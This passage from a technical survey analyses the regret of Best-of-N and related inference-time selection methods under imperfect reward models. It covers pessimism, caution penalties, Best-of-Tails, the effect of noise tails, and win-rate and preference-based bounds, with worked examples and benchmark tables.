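where λ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A selector can't list every possible answer, so it approximates this distribution from samples:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, r̂ − λ)/β has an average of 1 over the batch. This is the normalization step, and after sorting the scores it takes one pass through them.
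3. Go through the candidates one at a time. Reject any that score below λ, and accept each of the others with probability (r̂ − λ)/(1 − λ).
4. Submit the first accepted candidate.

Steps 3 and 4 are rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. The theoretical version uses a fresh batch for these steps, but the experimental version reuses the first batch. If the selector accepts nothing, the theoretical version submits an ordinary sample, while the experimental version uses Best-of-N.

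For the invented problem, a large batch gives a cut-off of about 0.55. Only the best response and the overrated answer score above it, and the selector accepts nearly every copy of either, so it submits whichever comes first. The best response is two and a half times as common as the overrated answer, so it comes first 71% of the time. Finding one of the two takes about 700 candidates on average, and a batch of 2,500 contains at least one of them 97% of the time.

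Drawing more candidates than that improves the estimate of λ and makes the selector more likely to accept something, but it doesn't give the overrated answer a further advantage. The selector's regret therefore levels off at about 0.29, while Best-of-N's approaches 1. The selector's regret can't fall to zero because the two answers have almost the same score and the only other evidence is their frequency, and on a different problem the rarer answer could be the right one.

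The general guarantee has the same shape. Once N is larger than about 1/β times a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most of order

√(C* · ε_RM²) + β · C* + ε_RM² / β

The second term is the regret from too much caution. With β = 0.01, the selector in the invented problem would submit the best response only 10% of the time and an ordinary worthless answer 86% of the time. The third term is the regret from too little caution. Setting β = ε_RM/√C* makes all three terms equal, and their total is of the same order as the lower bound. For C* = 1,000 and ε_RM = 0.02, this gives the 0.00063 used above. None of the terms contains N, so the rise with N is gone. The first term doesn't depend on β either, so tuning β can't remove the floor.

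This optimal setting again depends on C* and ε_RM, which nobody knows exactly. Huang and colleagues argue that β is still easier to tune than N, because the guarantee for a given β holds at every sufficiently large N. Their method needs somewhat more computation, since the number of candidates it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε_RM as the average error shrinks, compared with about 1/ε_RM^(2/3) for the best N in Best-of-N. They prove that no method with an optimal guarantee can avoid the 1/ε_RM growth.

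The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more common penalty in language model training than the chi-squared divergence, and it leads to weights proportional to exp(r̂/β). According to Huang and colleagues, the KL version can fail to achieve the optimal guarantee whatever the value of β. Rejection sampling with these weights can also require exp(1/β) candidates. For β = 0.1 that is about 22,000, whereas the chi-squared version needs on the order of 10.

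### Results on grade-school mathematics

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K with four language models and four reward models. They generated about 20,000 solutions to each problem and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them. With OASST, the smallest reward model, Best-of-N's accuracy first rose with N and then fell, even as the scores of the chosen solutions kept rising. The pessimistic method's accuracy rose and then stayed high.

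The table gives results for the weakest reward model, OASST, and the strongest, ARMO-RM. Best-of-N and pessimism both used 8,192 candidates, and pessimism used its best β. The figures are percentage changes relative to the language model's accuracy with one random answer, not percentage points.

| Language model | OASST, Best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, Best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
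| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST as the reward model, choosing the top-scoring of 8,192 solutions (Best-of-N) was worse than choosing one at random for all four language models. Pessimism was slightly better than random, but on the two Phi models the gain was smaller than its margin of error. With ARMO-RM, Best-of-N beat pessimism on all four models, by a wide margin on Mistral-7B. With Gemma-RM, pessimism was slightly better on all four, and with Llama-RM the two methods were within about one point of each other.

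The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept N fixed for Best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well tuned. Their explanation is that every answer on this benchmark is right or wrong, so the average and largest probability ratios are the same for a target that picks evenly among the correct solutions. In that case, their theory predicts that a well-tuned Best-of-N is close to optimal.

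The score distributions help explain ARMO-RM's success. Huang and colleagues plotted them for one GSM8K problem and found that its highest score for a correct solution was above its highest for a wrong one. In a large enough batch, the top-scoring solution is then always correct, so pessimism can only make the choice worse. On harder mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, pessimism usually did better with the weaker reward models, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. A small test on AlpacaEval, which measures win rates, was too noisy to separate the methods.

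### Best-of-N with several submissions

Submitting more answers offsets some of the harm from a large batch. Di and colleagues prove a lower bound for Best-of-N with k submissions, assuming that C* is at least 2k. If N is at most C*, the regret can be at least 1/4 even with a perfect reward model, because the batch may lack the best response. For larger N, there is a problem on which the regret is at least of order

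min( 1, √(N · ε_RM² / k) )

The construction uses 2k overrated answers that all score 1, while the best response scores just below 1. The overrated answers have a total probability of 4k/N, so about 4k of the N draws land on them. Those draws often include at least k different overrated answers, which then fill every place on the list. Each has a true reward ¼ · √(N · ε_RM² / k) below that of the best response. With N = 2,500, ε_RM = 0.02 and k = 10, the loss is 0.08.

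If N grows while k and the average error stay fixed, this lower bound rises to a constant, so Best-of-N is not scaling-monotonic. When N is of order C*, the bound becomes √(C* · ε_RM² / k), the best rate any method can achieve. Di and colleagues left open whether Best-of-N attains that rate. Huang and colleagues' upper bound has no factor of 1/√k, and Di and colleagues conjecture that proving a bound with that factor for Best-of-N may be "fundamentally infeasible".

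A short argument that is not in their paper settles most of the question in favour of Best-of-N. The squared errors of all N draws add up to at most N · ε_RM² on average. The k submitted answers are among those draws, so the smallest of their squared errors is at most N · ε_RM²/k on average. If the best response is in the batch but not on the list, the loss is at most ε_opt plus the smallest of the k errors, as in the proof for Best-of-Majority. Adding the chance that the batch lacks the best response gives

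Regret ≤ ε_opt + √( N · ε_RM² / k ) + (1 − 1/C*)^N

The last term falls exponentially as N grows, so it is small once N exceeds C* by a logarithmic factor. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N therefore attains the 1/√k rate up to a logarithmic factor. With C* = 1,000, ε_RM = 0.002 and N = 5,000, the last two terms add up to 0.15 for one submission and 0.05 for ten.

The middle term depends only on N/k, the number of candidates per submitted answer. Raising N alone increases the term, raising k alone reduces it, and multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged.

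### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Chi-squared pessimism treats all departures from the reference policy alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that this makes it too conservative, since some unusual answers are good. The paper's method, caution, instead estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model.

Caution adapts curiosity, an idea from reinforcement learning in which a program seeks out situations it predicts badly. It trains a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal activity at one layer. The network's prediction error is larger for answers unlike those in its training set. The selector subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each candidate's score and submits the candidate with the highest result. Training needs no labels for which answers are correct.

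Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model, OASST as the reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks in the table measure how well it transfers. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Caution (both) |
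|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution was 9.6 points more accurate than ordinary Best-of-N at N = 512. Yu and colleagues describe its improvement with N as monotonic, but in the table its accuracy falls 1.5 points after its peak. On the other two benchmarks, selection worked best without the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the highest-scoring of 512 answers was right less than 2% of the time. A penalty can't make such poor scores useful, and picking the most familiar-looking answer was much safer.

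Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution in its top 0.2%, and caution lowered the solution's score, probably because it did not present the final answer as instructed. Two further tests support the design. At N = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor copied the reward model's activity and 74.9% when it copied a random network's. Larger predictors copied the activity more accurately but selected worse answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to larger predictors predicting the activity well on unfamiliar answers too.

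Caution is consistent with the lower bound because it amounts to a new scorer with errors of its own. Yu and colleagues prove that its advantage over Best-of-N grows as √(log N), but only in a simplified setting where the true reward is linear in an answer's features and several other strong conditions hold.

### Adjusting the caution to the question

The GSM8K results suggest that the right amount of caution depends on the reward model, and it may also vary by question. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) set the level of caution for each question according to how its highest scores are distributed. They call a distribution heavy-tailed when many candidates score close to the maximum and light-tailed when very few do. Their analysis favours caution when the tail is heavy, because aggressive selection then adds little reward and increases exposure to scoring errors. When the tail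 is light, it favours aggressive selection, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the rare high-scoring candidates.

Their method, Best-of-Tails, scores N candidates and looks at the top √N of them, which is 32 when N is 1,024. From the gaps between these scores and the maximum possible score, it computes a standard statistic called the Hill estimator, κ. It then sets

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ_0)

where κ_0 is a reference value, in the experiments the median of κ over all questions. Finally, it picks a candidate at random with weights

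( 1 + (α − 1) · r̂ / λ )^( 1/(α − 1) )

where λ is now a fixed setting rather than a cut-off. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as they are under a KL penalty. At α = 2 they are linear, much as in inference-time pessimism, though without a cut-off that adjusts to the batch. With λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1. The ratio is 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

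Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice science questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. With best-of-N and its soft version, the score tended to rise while the true reward fell back. Inference-time pessimism avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and reached higher true rewards than pessimism. The pattern was the same on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended requests, where a second reward model was used in place of human judgement. κ varied widely between requests, which supports choosing α separately for each.

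The gain from Best-of-Tails depends on whether the shape of the score distribution is informative about the errors, and in the worst case it isn't. If answers A and B both score 1 but only one of those scores is accurate, Best-of-Tails gives every copy of A and B the same weight for any κ. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the Hill estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and that scores clustered around several values can make its estimate misleading.

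## One submitted answer when scoring errors are random

Worst-case bounds place the reward model's errors wherever they do most harm. If the errors fall at random instead, a larger batch may do no harm at all, even with the same average error. The simplest random model is

score = true reward + noise

A candidate here is a complete written solution or program, so a question can have many correct candidates with different scoring errors. Each sampled candidate gets its own noise, independent of its true reward, and scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

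*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) works out what this model implies for best-of-N with one submission. It builds on *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which described best-of-N in terms of score quantiles, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which showed that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur.

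### An average over score quantiles

An answer's quantile u is the share of the language model's draws that score below it. An answer with u = 0.99 outscores 99% of draws. Q(u) is the average true reward of the answers at quantile u.

A candidate at quantile u wins a batch of N if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so quantile u gets a weight of N · u^(N−1). The expected true reward of the submitted answer is therefore

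V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du,  for u from 0 to 1

If the best possible true reward is 1, the regret is 1 − V(N). With N = 1, all score percentiles have equal weight, so V(1) is the average true reward of a random pick. With N = 100, the top 1% of scores has 63% of the weight and the top 3% has 95%. For any large N, the top 1/N of scores has about 63% of the weight.

A fault at the top of the scores can therefore go unnoticed in small batches. Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in the top 0.1% of scores. Their values of V differ by at most 0.01 with 10 candidates, but by up to 0.63 with 1,000. The difference would barely affect the result of a benchmark that averages over all scores.

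An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current best. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that V can't fall unless Q falls somewhere, and that V can't change direction more often than Q does. V can still turn more than once, which contradicts a stronger theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that for any bounded true reward, V either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. For example, if answers are correct when their quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and wrong otherwise, the success rate is 40% with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so it turns twice. Averaging over easy and hard questions can also produce several turns, so such a Q is less artificial than it looks.

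### What an extreme score is evidence of

As N grows without limit, V approaches the value of Q at the very top, which is the average true reward of answers with extremely high scores. For right-or-wrong answers, a score of 3 means either a correct answer with an error of 2 or a wrong answer with an error of 3. Which explanation is more likely? By Bayes' rule,

odds that an answer with score s is correct = (odds before scoring) · p(s − 1) / p(s)

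where p is the probability density of the noise. The table applies this formula to three kinds of noise when 20% of all answers are correct. All three have a root-mean-square size of 0.71, so the average error is the same. The heavy-tailed noise is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Noise | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 40% | 83% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
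| Laplace | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Heavy-tailed | 69% | 69% | 53% | 28% | 21% |

A Gaussian density shrinks by a larger factor with each added unit of error, so an extra unit of error is very unlikely to explain a high score. An extreme score therefore probably comes from a correct answer, and regret slowly goes to zero as the number of candidates grows. In this example, the submitted answer is wrong about 3% of the time with 1,000 candidates and still about 0.3% of the time with a million.

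A Laplace density falls by the same factor for every extra unit of error. Above a certain score, a still higher score is therefore no better evidence of quality, and the success rate levels off.

With heavy-tailed noise, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. An extreme score therefore gives almost no information about whether the answer is correct, and the success rate returns to the 20% of a random pick as N grows. Moderately high scores are still informative, so best-of-N improves before it declines. Scores above 10 occur only about once in 12,000 draws here, but the decline starts at a much smaller N. For a question with half of its answers correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. The size of the noise hardly changes these numbers.

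The same division holds for graded rewards between fixed limits. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the noise density falls for very large errors. The limit of V is then

E[ R · exp(λR) ] / E[ exp(λR) ]

where R is the true reward of a random answer. An infinite λ, as with Gaussian noise, gives the best possible reward, and λ = 0 gives the plain average.

Kwa and colleagues had proved the two extreme cases for true rewards without an upper limit. If only answers scoring above a threshold are kept, then as the threshold rises, their average true reward grows without limit when the errors have sufficiently light tails, and returns to its starting value when the errors are heavy-tailed. They also showed that training a language model against a heavy-tailed score can raise the score without limit while barely changing the model, with no gain in true reward. Best-of-N can't raise scores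 that much with so little change from the original model. For scores with tails no heavier than exp(−t^θ), *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the winning score is at most of order (log N)^(1/θ). Despite this limit on the score, the true reward still returns to the average when the noise is of this type and θ is below 1.

"Heavy-tailed" here means that enormous errors are not very rare, which is not the sense in which Hsu and colleagues use the term.

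### The Laplace plateau

The Laplace row of the table follows from the density, which is proportional to exp(−|t|/b) for scale b. An answer with score s has error s − 1 if it is correct and s if it is wrong. When s is at least 1, neither error is negative, so the ratio p(s − 1)/p(s) is exp(1/b) however high the score. With b = 0.5, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. Multiplying the odds before scoring, 20 to 80 or 0.25, by this ratio gives odds of 1.85. The answer therefore has a 65% chance of being correct, which leaves a regret of about 0.35.

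A small batch is enough to reach this limit. About 15% of draws score above 1, so a batch of 30 contains at least one such draw more than 99% of the time. The winner is then correct 65% of the time, and increasing N further doesn't change that.

The plateau depends strongly on the noise and on the language model. It is 93% with b = 0.25 and 40% with b = 1. If only 1% of answers are correct, the plateau with b = 0.5 is 7%.

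The formula matches the one Agrawal and colleagues found for a verifier that accepts every correct response and a share α of the incorrect ones, with α = exp(−1/b). With Laplace noise of b = 0.5, the reward model therefore acts like a verifier that accepts 13.5% of incorrect responses.

Under Laplace noise, the reward model overrates half of the correct answers, and a large batch contains some with very high scores. This floor arises because wrong answers with even larger errors often score higher. It is therefore different from ε_opt, the amount by which the reward model underrates one particular answer. The average error does not determine the floor either, since Gaussian noise of the same size produces none.

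The two floors also respond differently to k. Gui and colleagues consider only one submission, but their model also covers several. Given the scores, each candidate's correctness is independent of the others'. The k highest-scoring candidates from a very large batch are therefore all wrong with probability 0.35^k, which is 12% for two submissions and 4% for three. This plateau persists as N grows but shrinks quickly with k, whereas ε_opt in the worst-case theorem remains for any k well below C*.

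### Noise that is largest on bad answers

Independent noise is a strong assumption. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton pointed out that if the reward model's only fault were the simplest kind of noise, true reward would always rise with the score. Their measured curves rose and then fell, so either the noise was of another kind or the reward model had some other fault. Kwa and colleagues also write that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

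Suppose that 20% of answers are correct and that the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on correct answers and 1 on wrong ones. Correct answers still score higher on average. But an answer that scores 1 is correct 45% of the time, compared with 33% at a score of 2 and 1.5% at a score of 3. As the batch grows, the success rate of best-of-N therefore approaches zero, far below the 20% of a random pick.

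This happens because the logarithm of a Gaussian density falls in proportion to s²/σ², so at high scores a difference in the width σ outweighs a one-unit difference in true reward. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if one level of true reward has the noisiest scores, V approaches that level. Noise that is largest on the best answers would therefore be harmless with enough candidates.

Selection can fail even when the errors average zero at each level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only middling answers have noisy scores, and all others have exact ones. The highest scores then go to the better of the middling answers, so selection never reaches the best ones.

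For right-or-wrong answers with Gaussian scores, Yano and colleagues reach the same conclusion and estimate where the decline begins. If correct and wrong answers have mean scores μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2 · (σ_w − σ_c)² ) )

This is about 7 in the example above. To test whether real scores fit the pattern, they applied six reward models to 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of the cases they tabulated, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. By this formula, large enough batches should often do harm.

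### Simulations

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 settings, one for each combination of three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of noise and six levels of correlation between score and true reward. Each setting had 20,000 batches of 512 candidates. Their main distribution was uniform, with true rewards between −1.73 and 1.73.

In 24 of the 54 settings with that distribution, V peaked and then fell by a statistically clear amount. All 24 had Student's t noise with six or fewer degrees of freedom. V kept rising under Gaussian noise and never clearly declined under Laplace noise. With 10 or 30 degrees of freedom, the theory predicts that V eventually returns to the average, but no clear decline had appeared by N = 512.

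A better reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32, and the size of the decline after that point shrank from 0.50 to 0.30.

Twelve more settings had Gaussian noise whose size depended on the true reward. When the noise was largest on good answers, V was always highest at N = 512, but when it was largest on bad answers, V clearly declined in four of six settings. The largest fall was 1.94, more than the distance from the average to the best possible reward, so selection had become worse than a random pick. In another of the four, the reward model put 83% of pairs in the right order (its rank accuracy).

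### Tests with real answers

Clear declines were rare in the tests with real answers and trained reward models. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically clear decline.

When the reward models saw only the answer, one of the eight curves declined. Tulu-3 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question alone does not explain it. Removing the question also changed the chat format, which may have contributed.

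A second test used PPE, a public collection for evaluating reward models, with 32 answers per question from four language models. In six of the 65 combinations of thirteen reward models and five tasks, the top-scoring eighth of answers had a smaller share of correct answers than the whole batch. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. The last column gives the fall in accuracy from the best N to N = 32, in percentage points.

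| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best N | Fall by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B met the strict criterion for a rise followed by a fall. The last four reward models preferred the wrong program in more than half of the pairs, so selecting by their scores made results worse with as few as two candidates. Ordinary ranking errors explain most of this failure, so it needs no special explanation at extreme scores.

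The high-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python and to have documentation. The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The programs that Eurus-7B scored in the top eighth were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did.

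Kwa and colleagues had also examined the Starling-7B reward model. Its scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama model were close to normally distributed, which they took as evidence of light-tailed errors. But light tails in the overall scores evidently don't guarantee good selection, which depends on how correct and wrong answers compare at the highest scores.

Declines in true reward are easier to find with weaker reward models. Khalaf and colleagues trained very small reward models on preference labels, a quarter of which were wrong in some runs, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates, N, grew.

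Gui and colleagues also tested a remedy on the PPE data. Using half of the questions, they checked whether answers with scores in the top eighth were less accurate than average. If so, they limited N to the value that worked best on those questions. This raised accuracy on the other half by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65. A soft version of best-of-N did about as well. Rank accuracy was nearly as good as the top-eighth check at predicting where a limit on N would help, and the difference was within the margin of error.

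Declines were rare in these tests, but that doesn't contradict the findings of Yano and colleagues. A larger variance among wrong answers implies a decline only eventually, and these batches stopped at 32 or 256 candidates. No finite batch can rule out a later decline. If one candidate in 10,000 received a heavy-tailed error and the rest Gaussian ones, the success rate with 100 candidates would change by at most one percentage point, but in the limit the whole benefit of selection would disappear. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves that results with a lot of computation generally can't be predicted from results with a little.

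## Other ways to measure error and success

A reward model that gives every answer half its true reward still ranks the answers perfectly. Yet its error at the best response is 0.5, and if true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its root-mean-square error is 0.29. By the bounds so far, it would count as a very poor reward model. Sriraman and Block object to squared error because rescaling a reward model changes its squared error but not which answers are selected.

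Their other objection concerns how reward models are trained. Developers rarely have true rewards to fit, so they usually ask people which of two answers is better and fit scores to the replies with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance of preferring y to y' depends only on r(y) − r(y'). Adding 5 to every score changes none of these chances, so comparisons can't determine even the zero point of the scale. Sriraman and Block also question whether a numerical true reward means anything if nobody ever observes one.

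The regret floor remains under all four alternative measures below, so it is not a by-product of squared error. The measures do change its size and how it depends on k.

### Pairwise error and win-rate

Sriraman and Block compare answers two at a time. For any reward function r, let

φ_r(y, y') = 1 if r(y) > r(y'),  ½ if they are equal,  0 otherwise

The pairwise error is the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward:

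ε_pw = E| φ_r̂(y, y') − φ_r*(y, y') |,  for y and y' drawn independently from π_ref

A reversed pair counts as a full error, and a pair tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. Success is now measured by the selector's win-rate, which is the average of φ_r*(y, y') when y is the selector's answer and y' is a draw from the reference policy. A random pick has a win-rate of 50%. Regret is now a target policy's win-rate minus the selector's.

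A reward model can have a low pairwise error and a high squared error, or the reverse. The reward model that halves every score has a pairwise error of zero, but its squared error can be large. If most answers are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors can reverse a large share of the pairs while the squared error stays close to zero.

Pairwise error can also be high on right-or-wrong tasks even when a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one. If 20% of answers are correct, 68% of random pairs are true ties. If the model never gives two answers the same score, each tie counts as half an error, so its ε_pw is 0.34. The measure therefore suits essays and chat replies better than mathematics, unless the reward model only accepts or rejects answers.

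### Best-of-N under win-rate

The upper bound for Best-of-N has one term for scoring errors and one for failing to sample good enough answers. The second uses the excess mass of the target,

E_M = E[ max( 0, π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M ) ],  for y drawn from π_ref

which is the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. Up to a constant factor, Sriraman and Block prove that

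Regret ≤ N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M,  with M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

The first term rises with N and the second falls, so Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking. An intermediate step of the proof gives a slightly sharper bound with explicit constants. For any M, the regret is at most (M + N) · ε_pw + E_M + ½ · exp(−N/M).

A target policy that always returns an essay from the true top 10% has a win-rate of 95%. It gives no essay more than ten times the probability that the reference policy does, so E_M is zero at M = 10. If the reward model gets only one pair in a thousand wrong, which is a demanding standard, the regret of Best-of-N is at most 0.06 with 39 candidates, but with 1,000 candidates the bound is above 1 and therefore useless. If it gets one pair in ten wrong, the bound is useless for this target at any N.

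The matching lower bound applies to every selection method. For any ε below ½, there are a reward model with pairwise error at most ε, a true reward and a target for which the regret is at least

⅙ · min over M of ( M · ε + E_M )

The proof uses a case where every answer has the same score and the good answers lie in a small region that the target picks often but the method seldom picks. The resulting lower bound does not depend on N, so more candidates can't get below it. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor.

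Under squared error and expected reward, Best-of-N can fall well short of optimal even with the best N when the target spreads its choices over several answers. It does not have this weakness under win-rate. Sriraman and Block also prove that the win-rate regret of inference-time pessimism can be arbitrarily many times that of their own method, even with the best setting for each.

Their method removes the rise with N. It draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score and submits one of these at random. The regret is at most of order

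E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N

In the essay example with M = 10, the method picks at random from the best 100 of 1,000 candidates, and the constants in the proof bound its regret at about 0.02. As the batch grows, the 1/N term shrinks toward zero, but the M · ε_pw term remains. Someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N is not a concern.

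Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval measure win-rate against a strong outside model rather than against the reference policy. For this measure, the bounds contain an extra factor L, the largest ratio of the outside model's probability for an answer to the reference policy's. L could be enormous for long texts from a much stronger model. Whether the factor is necessary is an open question.

### Several submissions under win-rate

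Sriraman and Block consider only one submitted answer, but the proof for Best-of-Majority extends to win-rate in a few lines that are not in their paper. Let e(y) be the reward model's average pairwise error when it compares y with a random draw. The average of e(y) over the reference policy is ε_pw.

Suppose the filter works but the best response is not on the list. Each submitted answer y_i scored at least as high as y*, so its win-rate is at most e(y*) + e(y_i) below that of y*. Each also has a probability of at least 1/(4C*), so the k values e(y_i) add up to at most 4C* · ε_pw. The smallest is at most 1/k of that, which gives

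Loss in win-rate ≤ e(y*) + 4C* · ε_pw / k

The split between average error and error at the best response therefore does not depend on squared error. The average part shrinks faster, as 1/k instead of 1/√k, because these errors add up without squaring.

The other part is again a floor. In the example of the six equally scored translations, the perfect one has a win-rate of 97.5% and each near-miss 82.5%, so missing the perfect one lowers the win-rate by 0.15. With three submissions, the average loss is therefore at least 0.075 for any selector, compared with 0.025 in true reward. Win-rate doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so the loss would be the same if the near-misses had a true reward of 0.9999.

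### Why a small pairwise error can hide a large loss

Measures that ignore the size of reward gaps can also hide a serious failure. Suppose answers A and B each appear once in 1,000 draws and both score 1, but one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0.01. Every other answer has a true reward and a score of 0. The reward model is wrong only about the pair A and B, so ε_pw is one in a million. But a selector with one submission can't distinguish A from B, so its expected-reward regret is at least 0.495 either when A is the better answer or when B is. Choosing the wrong one lowers the win-rate by only 0.001, because either answer beats nearly everything else. Squared error does reflect the problem, with a root-mean-square error of 0.03.

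Sriraman and Block prove a more extreme version in which true rewards have no upper limit. The pairwise error and the excess mass can then both approach zero while the expected-reward regret is arbitrarily large.

The right measure depends on the task. If the true reward is the share of tests a program passes, the size of the reward matters and win-rate can mislead. Win-rate is closer to what people can check when the only evidence of quality is which of two replies people prefer. On right-or-wrong tasks the choice of measure hardly matters, because a ten-point gain in accuracy is always a five-point gain in win-rate.

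### Giving large errors more weight

Aminian and colleagues keep expected true reward as the goal but replace the mean squared gap with

ε_β = (1/β) · log E[ exp( β · (r*(y) − r̂(y))² ) ],  for y drawn from π_ref

where β is also the sharpness of soft best-of-N. Near β = 0 this is the ordinary mean squared gap, and as β grows it approaches the largest squared gap on any answer. For the earlier reward model that is exact except for underrating a one-in-1,000 best response by 0.63, the square root of ε_β is 0.02 near β = 0, 0.07 at β = 10 and 0.58 at β = 100.

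With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of soft best-of-N is at most

√ε_β · ( √C_r̂ + √C* ) + √( 2 · log( 1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/N ) ) + (log C*)/β

Here C_r̂ is one divided by the probability that the reference policy produces a top-scoring answer. Only the middle term depends on N, so adding candidates does not reduce the first term. With C_r̂ = 1,000, the middle term is 0.44 at 10,000 candidates and 0.14 at 100,000. k does not appear in any term.

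For ordinary Best-of-N, β is infinite and the last term vanishes, so nothing in the bound rises with N. This does not contradict the worst-case results of Huang and colleagues, because the bound uses the largest error on any answer. It therefore counts a badly overrated answer in full even when N is small and the batch is unlikely to contain that answer.

In this limit, the three-part breakdown of the loss gives a better bound than the theorem. If no score is off by more than e, Best-of-N loses at most 2e once the best response is in the batch, and this bound has no coverage coefficient. A floor remains, and raising k does not lower it. Suppose 2k answers each have probability 1/C* and a score of 1 − e, but one has a true reward of 1 and the others 1 − 2e. The averaging argument then gives a regret of at least e. Adding more near-misses doesn't make each one less harmful, because a limit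 on the largest error applies to each response separately, not to their total error.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection with the small language model OLMo-2 1B, using another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, but it fell less with soft selection. Their theory also suggests an advantage for soft selection, but it compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that soft selection has lower regret.

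### Preferences that no score can represent

Group preferences can form a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can represent such a cycle. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) therefore uses a preference model, which estimates the share of people who would prefer one answer to another. The model's error, ε, is the root-mean-square gap between the estimated and true shares over random pairs of answers.

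With cycles there may be no best response, so the goal becomes a random choice of answer that no other answer beats more than half the time. The duality gap measures the shortfall. If some answer beats the selector's choice 55% of the time and none does better, the gap is 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 0.1. The Best-of-Nash method draws N candidates, queries the preference model on every pair, and computes the equilibrium of the resulting two-player game, which gives the probabilities for its random choice. Hosseini and colleagues prove that

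Duality gap ≤ 3 · ε · C_uni  once N ≥ 4 · log(2/ε) · C_uni

where C_uni is one divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. N appears only in the condition. Beyond that size, more candidates don't improve the guarantee.

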